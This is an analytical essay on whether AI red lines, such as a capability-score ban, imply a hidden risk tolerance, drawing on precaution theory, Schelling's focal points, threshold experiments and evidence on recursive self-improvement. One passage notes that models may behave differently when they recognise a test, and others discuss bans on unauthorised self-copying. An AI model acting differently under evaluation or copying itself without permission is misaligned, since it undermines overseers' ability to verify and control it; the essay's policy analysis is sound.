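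Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, offers a version that doesn't use maximin or require that probabilities be missing altogether. He holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Policymakers then choose a safety target and look for the weakest standard of evidence that they can apply without contradicting themselves. Suppose the target is to prevent any AI-assisted attack that kills more than 10,000 people. If bare possibility were enough evidence, the same standard would also count against the treaty, because a ban could conceivably start a war that killed as many. The drafters would have to raise the standard until it supported the ban without also supporting its repeal. Among the measures that pass this consistency test, Steel would choose the least costly.

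Even rules that use no probabilities can lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Hansson's in which a lake is dying and scientists don't know why. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary, or may fail. It would do some harm to animals that drink the water, valued at −5, while the death of the lake is valued at −12. Under maximin, the lake should not be treated, because the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without. A rival rule, minimax regret, minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Under that rule, the lake should be treated, because the largest shortfall is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Two governments with the same evidence and values could therefore draw different lines because they follow different rules. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that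 no single rule, Gardiner's included, captures what people mean by precaution.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons to focus on the worst case, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance, and only the first supports the reply. Someone who is averse to ambiguity has no sharp probabilities, so they decide as if the unfavourable ones were correct. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. A government that drew its line purely out of risk avoidance could have had a precise estimate of the danger at 60, and its line would then contain a hidden risk tolerance, though a cautious one.

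### Three models of the same line

Suppose three teams of analysts each estimate the yearly risk from a model that scores 60. They disagree about how much good instructions would help an amateur who wants to grow and release a pathogen. Their estimates are 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, and each team can defend its method.

An observer who wants a single implied tolerance has to combine these answers. The obvious way is a weighted average,

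*p\** = *w*₁ × 0.000001 + *w*₂ × 0.001 + *w*₃ × 0.05,

where the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ express how much the drafter trusts each team and add up to 1. The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on 1 in a million | Weight on 1 in 1,000 | Weight on 1 in 20 | Implied tolerance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 1.7% |
| 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

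If the drafter weights the teams equally, the most pessimistic team's answer makes up 98% of the average. Even if the drafter gives that team a weight of only 1%, its answer makes up about half. People who disagree about the drafter's tolerance therefore disagree mostly about how much weight the drafter gave that team.

An observer cannot settle this from the line at 60, because it gives only one equation, in which both the weights and the tolerance are unknown. Any tolerance from 1 in a million to 1 in 20 fits the line if the drafter held suitable beliefs. A drafter who tolerates a good deal of risk but fears the worst may draw the same line as an optimistic one who tolerates very little.

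A second line would help. Suppose the same governments also ban certain models because of the risk of cyber-attack, and all three teams agree that the risk at that line is 1 in 1,000. If the governments apply the same tolerance to equally severe harms, that tolerance must be 1 in 1,000. The observer can then use the equation for the biological line to work out that the governments gave the most pessimistic team a weight of at most 2%. So the implied-tolerance argument is stronger when a government has drawn many lines, at least if its tolerance is consistent.

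*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends keeping several risk models and considers averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted past weather well, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would largely reflect somebody's judgement. More usefully for defenders of precaution, the paper also suggests that risk models that give very different figures may still rank the available safeguards in the same order. If all three teams think that inspections reduce the danger more than a reporting rule does, the governments can choose inspections without deciding whose figure is right.

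Some drafters will refuse to assign weights. They would describe the risk at 60 as somewhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 20, and say that any single figure would be false precision. This position is coherent but still open to criticism, because they permitted the model knowing that the yearly risk could defensibly be estimated at 1 in 20. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 even on the most pessimistic estimate, they would have had to lower the line by 34 points, to 26, assuming as before that risk rises tenfold every 20 points. They may not have believed that the risk was 1 in 20, but they accepted the possibility that it was, and the public would probably want to know that.

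### Whether a coherent drafter must have probabilities

Decision theorists make the more technical objection that a drafter who chooses sensibly acts as if she had probabilities, even if she insists that she has none.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in 1954. He considered a person who ranks acts, where each act has some consequence in every possible state of the world. His main conditions were these:

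- The person can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same consequence in certain states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How much she values a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which she receives it, and which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
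- She is not indifferent between all consequences, and she can divide the possible states so finely that changing what happens in one tiny part never reverses a strict preference.

Savage proved that such a person chooses as if she assigned a probability to each event and a numerical value to each consequence, and then picked the act with the highest expected value.

Abraham Wald, another statistician, obtained a related result from a weaker requirement. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states and options, the losses are known, and the chooser may also pick between options at random. Then anyone who avoids dominated options chooses one that minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. This seems to help the implied-tolerance argument, because it would be odd for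 a government to claim a right to choose a dominated option.

But Wald's result guarantees only that some suitable probabilities exist, and there may be many. Suppose the world is either safe or dangerous, and the governments can draw the line at 40, 60 or 80. The following losses, which are invented, combine forgone benefits with harm from attacks:

| Line | Loss if the world is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
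|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 8 |
| 60 | 2 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 100 |

Let *q* be the probability that the world is dangerous. The expected losses are 6 + 2*q* for the line at 40, 2 + 18*q* for 60, and 100*q* for 80. The line at 60 has the lowest expected loss whenever *q* is between about 2.4% and 25%, so an observer who knows every figure in the table can narrow *q* only to a tenfold range. In practice the observer would not know the losses, and different losses would give a different range. To turn *q* into a risk tolerance, the observer would also have to know how likely a catastrophe is in each kind of world.

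Savage's result is stronger because it gives unique probabilities, but it requires the person's complete ranking of all possible acts. A treaty reveals only one choice from a short list, which is not enough to determine unique probabilities.

The example also shows that a government can act as if it had a probability without having one. A government that follows maximin would choose 40, because the worst loss from that choice is 8. It would then act as if *q* were at least 25%, even if it had never formed a view on *q*.

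Defenders of precaution can also reject Savage's conditions. People who choose A and D from Ellsberg's urn violate the sure-thing principle. Yellow loses in both A and B and wins in both C and D, so by Savage's standards it should make no difference, but it changes which colour they prefer to bet on. Savage's first condition, that people can compare every pair of acts, is doubtful too, since they may be unable to do so under deep uncertainty. The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that precautionary principles conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice. The economist Alan Randall replied that Peterson had assumed a full list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods. These are the ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, and people turn to precaution when they don't have them.

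Someone who gives up Savage's conditions may face a series of offers, each acceptable when it arrives, that together leave her worse off whatever happens, unless she plans ahead. This is a good reason for one official to aim at coherence over her career. It's less clear that it applies to a treaty negotiated by dozens of governments with different beliefs. Even if each government's ranking is coherent, majority voting can produce a collective preference for a line at 40 over 60, 60 over 80, and 80 over 40. In that case there is no single ranking from which to derive a probability.

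The theorems therefore don't show that a particular red line reflects a particular risk tolerance. They are still a problem for drafters who make many related decisions, because the more of those decisions are consistent with each other, the fewer sets of probabilities are compatible with them.

### Which threats are credible

No sensible version of precaution covers every imaginable threat. Hopster mentions the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health. The feared harm is enormous, but the fear seems to have no credible scientific basis, so precaution isn't warranted. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this restriction an anti-paranoia requirement. Carter and Peterson call it a *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Nuclear regulators similarly distinguished credible from incredible reactor accidents.

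This is a problem for the reply, because the boundary looks like a probability. Gardiner's first condition was that probabilities are missing or insecure, and his fourth was that the outcomes are realistic. If a drafter has no idea how probable an outcome is, it's hard to see how she can call it realistic. Hopster concedes that where people have enough evidence to treat a threat as real, they could in principle express that evidence as a probability, if only a very imprecise one. He therefore takes Gardiner's first condition to mean that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent.

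A government can also derive a cut-off from how much worse it considers one mistake than another. Supporters of precaution often say that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Suppose a government thinks that permitting a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as banning a harmless one. To minimise its expected loss, it should ban any model that has more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being dangerous.

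The philosopher and ethicist David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. He would judge a threat by whether the hypothesis behind it is coherent, explains the evidence, and has precedents or close analogies. A threat could pass this test even if people thought it almost impossible. The test describes fairly well how scientists decide what to investigate, but it is a less convincing basis for bans, because a government would find it hard to justify restricting a useful model over a threat it considers almost impossible.

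The three-model example suggests a better answer, which is that a cut-off for credibility requires only a lower limit on the probability. Suppose the governments ignore any threat with a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic team puts the risk at 1 in 20, so if the governments give that team a weight of 1%, its estimate alone contributes 1 in 2,000 and the threat counts as credible. If they give it a weight of 0.1% and trust the most optimistic team for the rest, the total is only about 1 in 20,000 and they would ignore the threat. So they need some view of the weights, but only enough to be confident that the pessimistic team deserves more than about 0.2%. They can believe this without knowing whether the right weight is 1% or 33%, even though the risk at the line would be many times higher at 33%.

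Carter and Peterson object to multiplying an estimate by the trust one places in it. The less the governments trust the estimate, the smaller the product and the easier it is to dismiss the threat, yet greater uncertainty should make people more careful. Hopster answers that their objection confuses two outcomes. If analysts doubt an estimate that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, they should take a rise of two metres more seriously. But once they have settled on the worst realistic outcome, weaker evidence for that outcome makes it less credible. In the same way, doubts about the pessimistic team's work make the attack it described less credible. Those doubts may also be a reason to look into a larger attack that none of the teams considered, but the governments would have to assess that threat separately.

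The implied-tolerance argument is partly right here. A government that ignores threats below 1 in 10,000 accepts them, which is a risk tolerance in the ordinary sense. Twenty independent threats just below the cut-off would together amount to a yearly risk of about 1 in 500. Drafters who rely on precaution should therefore publish the cut-off, or at least the standard of evidence they use in its place. But nobody can infer from the cut-off how much risk the governments accept from a model that scores 59, because it applies only to threats they set aside, and the treaty addresses one they took seriously.

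### Why the line is not lower

The reply is weakest at explaining why the governments didn't stop at 40, because an unknown probability is as good a reason for caution at 40 as at 60.

Maximin cannot supply the missing explanation. If a model that scores 59 could contribute to a pandemic, so could one that scores 39, though presumably less often. The worst outcome is the same under both lines, and maximin ignores how often it happens. A rule that Peterson formulated in 2003 has a similar defect, because it removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a certain level. On the invented curve, even a model that scores 0 adds some risk, so the rule would remove every line and leave only a ban on all models, or nothing if the ban also carried some chance of catastrophe.

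*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) formalizes this kind of difficulty by proving impossibility theorems for two plausible versions of the principle. The theorems illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. One could conclude that we should never make such trade-offs, or that precaution is not a good decision rule. Neither conclusion helps a government that permits models up to 60 because they are useful and forbids the rest as a precaution.

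Governments could put the line where the evidence stops. Suppose researchers have tested models up to 60 by asking untrained volunteers to complete the laboratory steps for a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, and none succeeded. Nobody has run such a trial with stronger models. The governments then have a reason to set the line at 60 rather than 40, because they have some evidence about models between 40 and 60 and very little about stronger ones. They would raise the line as testing progressed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar precautionary defaults, which are cautious assumptions that regulators use until they get better information.

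It is the best version of the reply, though it still requires judging how much evidence is enough. If the trial had 50 volunteers and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 volunteers and no successes. A government that accepts the smaller trial accepts more doubt about the models it permits, but not a known probability of catastrophe, since the trial doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack or whether they would get past the later stages.

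The governments could also appeal to proportionality and say, following Steel, that they chose the line that sacrifices the least benefit while meeting their safety target. This works only if they can explain why 60 meets the target and 70 does not, which requires some estimate of the danger. Or they could say that a line at 40 would sacrifice too much benefit. They would then be weighing a reduction in danger against a loss of benefits, and we could infer more about their beliefs from that comparison than from the line itself.

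Suppose the governments refuse to lower the line to 40 because they say it would delay new medicines and so cause 100 deaths a year, and suppose the catastrophe they fear would kill a million people. If they count all these lives equally and want to minimise expected deaths, they must think that the lower line would reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 10,000. Moving from 60 to 40 removes nine tenths of the risk on the invented curve. On the most pessimistic team's estimate, that is a reduction of 4.5 percentage points, which would save 45,000 lives a year on average. The governments can refuse to lower the line only if they give that team's estimate a weight of about 0.2% or less. Their reason for not going lower therefore commits them to a fairly confident view that the pessimists are wrong, even if they began by saying that nobody knows the probability.

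The governments could avoid this by refusing to compare the two kinds of loss, as Aldred's reading of Gardiner allows. But if no quantity of medicine can compensate for a pandemic, they have no obvious reason to permit the model that scores 59. Precaution can explain why there is a line and why it is well below 80. But unless the evidence really stops at 60, the governments need another reason for choosing that number. For example, it might be the lowest limit their rivals would agree to, or the highest that inspectors could reliably test.

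## The reply that a red line exists to be agreed on and checked

If the governments chose 60 because it was the lowest limit their rivals would sign, the line is mainly a way to get parties who disagree to behave alike. One government may estimate the yearly risk at a score of 60 to be 1 in a million, and another 1 in 20. Even if they never agree on the risk, both can promise to build nothing that scores above 60, and each can test whether the other has kept its promise. On this view a red line resembles the rule that everyone drives on the left, which works because everyone follows it and can be written without a probability.

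### Why "no nuclear weapons" holds

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked what they expected the other person to pick. A focal point is an option that attracts people in this way because it stands out.

Enemies at war also have to guess at each other's rules. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling lists limits armies might have placed on poison gas, such as using it only against soldiers or only in defence. Some of these might have made sense, but each side could only guess what the other would propose, and "no gas" was the easiest rule for both to guess. "No nuclears" is just as simple. If the rule allowed ten nuclear weapons,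 he asks, why not "eleven or twenty or a hundred"?

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) argued that this convention was much of the reason nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It survived even though the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was a poor match for the physical harm they could do. By about 1960 engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the taboo should not cover them. President Eisenhower had said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false. Their opponents argued that once an army had used a small nuclear weapon, there would be no natural place to stop.

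Keeping the line simple meant forbidding things that looked harmless or even useful. Engineers proposed using "peaceful" nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, but critics feared that the world would get used to nuclear blasts. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without giving reasons.

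It's hard to infer a risk tolerance from a line like this. In March 1945 American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with conventional incendiaries. The nuclear taboo doesn't forbid such a raid, but it does forbid a nuclear depth charge that might kill one submarine crew far out at sea. No limit on deaths would allow the raid and rule out the depth charge. The depth charge might start a nuclear war, which could make it the more dangerous of the two, but the taboo creates part of that danger because everyone has treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as the point of no return.

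Luck may have played a part in the sixty years without nuclear use, as Schelling acknowledged, so those years do not prove that the convention worked. He also recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Governments kept to the convention without settling whether Snow was right. But it could still have been lost, because an all-or-nothing line is vulnerable to a small breach in a sympathetic cause. In 1954, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered using atomic bombs to relieve the French at Dien Bien Phu, and according to the historian McGeorge Bundy, one of their aims was to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

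### Rules that leave facts out

Legal theorists have explained why a rule may work better if it ignores some relevant facts. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer discusses a restaurant that bans dogs so that its customers can eat undisturbed. The rule keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog and lets in a screaming child. A doorman with perfect judgement could do better by admitting only animals that would behave, but a real doorman would have to argue with every owner, and most owners think their own dog behaves well. Schauer regards rules partly as a way of allocating power, because they take a decision away from people whom the rule-maker doesn't trust to make it.

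In a 1992 article, Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they make more economic sense when the same situation keeps recurring. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so Kaplow's argument by itself might favour judging each model individually. The case for a red line agreed between rival states depends more on Schauer's argument. These states have no court that they all trust to decide which models are too dangerous, so under a standard each would judge its own.

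Suppose the invented treaty replaced its line at a score of 60 with a ban on any model that adds a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000. A government wants to keep a model that scores 70. Using the invented curve, other countries' analysts put its risk at about 3.2 in 1,000. They assume, as before, that 100 people a year will attempt an attack and that one in ten will get past the safeguards. The government's own analysts assume 50 people and one in twenty, so their estimate is a quarter as large, about 0.8 in 1,000, which makes the model legal.

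Neither assumption is absurd, and experience is unlikely to show that they are wrong. Even if the higher estimate is right, there is a 97% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. A government that can dispute the estimate can therefore stay under the ceiling without changing its model.

Governments can cheat on a test score too, by submitting a weakened version of a model. The model itself might also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025), a report on the Athens Roundtable's discussion of red lines, notes that researchers have already seen advanced systems do this. But inspectors with access to the model can run the test again, and they have no such way to check a forecast of how many would-be terrorists there will be next year. This advantage depends on access, and many of the Roundtable's participants feared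 that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate better when they know exactly where a danger begins. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Ten groups played each of four versions of a game. The experimenters had climate negotiations in mind but did not mention climate to the players.

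Each player started with €11, plus a separate €20 to cover any debts, and could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pot. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip in the pot earned every player €0.05. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Then they all contributed at the same time, without seeing what the others gave.

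In the first version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten players gave 15 chips, each ended with €12.50, and if nobody gave any, each ended with a €4 loss. When the other nine had given 135 chips between them, a player who held back one of the last 15 saved €0.95 but lost €15.

In another version, a computerised wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Each chip above 100 reduced the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, contributing a €1 chip returned €0.20 to the contributor and €2 to the group. Each player therefore did best by keeping their own €1 chips, even though the group did best if it contributed all 200 chips.

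Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold. In each of the other two, a single player gave far less than they had promised. When the threshold was unknown, no group avoided the loss. On average, these groups proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77.

In the remaining two versions, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided it when they knew the threshold, and none did when the threshold was also unknown. So the players could cooperate without knowing how bad the loss would be, as long as they knew what would trigger it. That is encouraging for governments that disagree about how much damage an AI catastrophe would do.

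In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tried narrower ranges with 300 new players. The first and last rows of the table come from the earlier experiment.

| Where the threshold could lie | Chips needed to be safe | Average contributed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
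| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed about where theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its giver €0.95, net of the €0.05 payment, and reduces the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. It is therefore worth giving only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. With a range of 10, the six groups that were not entirely safe still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 20, the most generous group gave 139 chips, one too few to reach the bottom of the range.

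These results support the claim that a known danger point helps people cooperate, but they don't show that an agreed line has the same effect when nobody knows where the danger begins. In the game, falling short of 150 triggered the loss. A government that builds a model scoring 61 doesn't trigger a catastrophe by crossing the treaty's line, so fear of catastrophe gives it little reason to stop at exactly 60. The outcome of the game also depended on everyone's total contributions, whereas one badly guarded AI model might be enough to cause a disaster.

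A later experiment comes closer to testing an agreed line when the danger point is unknown. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed money over ten rounds, and the average of the players' proposals became the group's agreed target. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. When they knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten groups avoided the loss. When it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, their average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%. They pledged less than the agreed target and contributed less than they had pledged. Agreeing on a target evidently did not make up for not knowing the threshold, but the target was also not binding.

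None of these experiments tested a line with penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties where the danger point is uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Figures from their own game suggest why this could work. Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the players agree to give 20 chips each and to fine anyone who gives fewer. If the other nine comply, a player who cheats can gain at most €8 on average, by giving only the ten cheap chips. A fine above €8 removes the temptation even if the players don't know where the threshold is, but they need someone who can count the chips and collect the fine.

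### Why the line is at 60

Coordination explains why governments would want a sharp line, but not why they would put it at 60. It hardly matters which side of the road drivers agree to use, because both are equally safe, but a treaty line at 40 would be as sharp as one at 60 and, on the invented curve, would leave a tenth of the risk. If the governments reach 60 by haggling, each model at the line still adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, whatever the negotiators intended.

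Hurlstone's experiment shows how a group can settle on a risky number. In one version, the players learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their proposals clustered around $120, which left a 50% chance of the loss. Another $2 from each player would have brought the total to $132 and removed the risk. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that the groups did not follow the precautionary principle. The players may have judged a 50% risk acceptable, or they may have settled on the middle of the range because it stood out. The risk was the same either way, so an observer can't tell from its size whether the players judged it acceptable.

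Defenders of red lines can make the same distinction. If parties choose a position because it stands out, their choice is not evidence that they judged the remaining risk acceptable. The best example of such a position is "none". A state that supports "no nuclear weapons" may never have compared the risk of using none with the risk of using one or two. Someone should still estimate the residual risk, but the estimate would not reveal a hidden decision to accept it.

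This defence is weaker for a number like 60. Negotiators would more naturally choose 60 than 59 or 61 because round numbers stand out a little, but 50 and 70 are just as round. Suppose the governments considered only multiples of ten and chose the highest one whose risk they could accept. Their risk tolerance would then lie between the risk at 60 (1 in 1,000) and the risk at 70 (3.2 in 1,000). Rounding makes the implied tolerance less exact, but the governments still have one.

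The present state of technology can also be a focal point. Governments could agree to permit nothing more capable than the best model that exists on the day they sign. Everyone could see where the line was, but its position would depend on the signing date, so governments would accept whatever risk the industry had reached by then, possibly without having estimated it.

### Which AI red lines have a "none"

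The 76 experts in the Athens Roundtable's discussion considered a ban on any AI system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own. Zero is the obvious limit, and no state would have to defend it against a limit of one or two, but checking compliance would be much harder than agreeing on the limit. Participants warned that inspectors would always struggle to tell whether a human had made the launch decision or merely rubber-stamped the AI's. Nuclear states would presumably also be reluctant to let inspectors into their command systems.

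Zero is also a clear limit for self-copying without permission. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, suggests that this line is easier to define than one against power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. An AI system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not be seeking power. For unclear cases, the post proposes defining which conduct is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not, and using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. That could produce a workable rule, but negotiators would have to argue over each case, so the boundary would not be a focal point.

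The Global Call combines self-replication and self-improvement in one red line, although a complete ban is still workable only for self-replication. Participants in the Athens Roundtable pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. According to The Future Society, it would be hard to justify any limit on how much further this may go as non-arbitrary. The participants discussed one all-or-nothing rule, a ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while in use. This rule would be easy to state, but it would still let companies use one model to write the training code for the next.

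International law already bans biological weapons outright, but help with them comes in degrees. Several participants wanted courts to extend the weapons conventions to AI. A court could readily rule that no AI system may build a biological weapon, but for anything less it would still have to decide how much help is too much. The same problem arises with red lines on manipulation, where the participants could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation.

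A limit on training compute has no such natural position. Powers of ten stand out, but that doesn't help anyone choose between the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁴ in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the danger steady. The nuclear taboo grew stronger each year that nobody broke it, but a compute limit that changed every few years could hardly gain strength this way, and someone would have to justify each new figure. Compute is attractive because inspectors can check it, but choosing 10²⁴ over 10²⁵ probably reflects a judgement about danger.

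Even when a red line allows none of a behaviour, inspectors may need a probability threshold to decide whether an AI system complies. The OECD post proposes that developers show with high confidence, before release, that their systems will not cross a line, much as nuclear operators must prove extremely low probabilities of failure. According to the post, developers of current language models probably could not do this. Nobody can test a model on every possible instruction, so regulators enforcing a ban on unauthorised copying would have to decide how small a chance of it to accept. That figure would be a risk tolerance for breaches of the line. Regulators could avoid setting one only by waiting to punish copying after it has happened.

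## Is there risk just below the line, and does permitting it mean accepting it?

The implied-tolerance argument assumes that risk rises smoothly with capability and that permitting a risk means accepting it. If risk instead stays negligible up to some point and then jumps, governments can draw the line well before the jump and leave only negligible risk below it. Where a sizeable risk remains, defenders of red lines can reply that governments permit many things they don't accept.

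### Self-improvement as a candidate for a jump

Most dangers that campaigners want to prohibit seem to grow by degrees. A model that gives slightly better advice about pathogens probably helps slightly more people. The leading candidate for an exception is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI system designs a better one.

On 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect, which organises events on AI safety, in publicly urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Companies recognise an RSI threshold but set, measure and judge their own limits. The signatories want governments to build on those limits and establish a common threshold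 that independent bodies verify.

The signatories' argument is about speed. They don't claim that catastrophe suddenly becomes more likely at some level of capability, though the word "threshold" suggests such a jump. Their demand is temporary, so whoever lifts the limit will set a risk tolerance, just as whoever ended a complete halt to AI development would.

It is unclear where RSI starts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, note that others use it for any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model's. Still others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Developers already use AI to build AI, so under the loosest definition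 they crossed the line long ago. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asks how to tell routine AI development from RSI.

Whether self-improvement could produce a jump depends partly on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it with a quantity *A*, the efficiency of AI algorithms. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. Suppose *A* rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The rate of new discoveries then changes by *E* per cent, where

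*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent figure is well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product *b* × *c* is the feedback through AI, where *c* is how much improved algorithms raise a model's capability and *b* is how much a more capable model speeds up discovery. If *E* is below 1, progress slows unless developers keep adding people or chips. If *E* is above 1, progress keeps getting faster even if developers add no more of either, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

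The model contains a sharp threshold at *E* = 1, but an inspector could easily miss a company crossing it because the effects appear gradually. Suppose two companies' algorithms both start out improving at a rate that would triple their efficiency in a year, with *E* constant at 0.9 in one company and 1.1 in the other. After a year, the first company's algorithms would be 2.8 times as efficient as at the start, and the second's 3.2 times. After five years, the figures would be about 80 and 2,900.

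Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of where AI development stood. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In the data they used, research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort seemed to yield about 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency raised the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points would have to increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

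The actual figure seemed to be lower. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, since people overestimate such gains. But they also think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

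Evidence from November 2026 strengthens the case. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

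Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model. By Cunningham's rough method, a doubling would exceed the 15% requirement if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than the weaker one. But these were informal polls, and productivity gains overstate research gains, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

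Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much research labour must speed up. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress without extra compute requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Cotra says that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

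The extrapolation may fail at several points. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because friction increases as developers add computing power and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues list possible shortages of data, chips and computing power for experiments. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in all tasks. Segerie, the red-lines campaigner, does not expect a sharp transition on the way to superintelligence either, and gives this as a reason to draw lines early, since people could pass the point of no return without noticing.

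METR's researchers don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where RSI would lead. So a jump is possible, but nobody has shown that one is coming or said where it would be.

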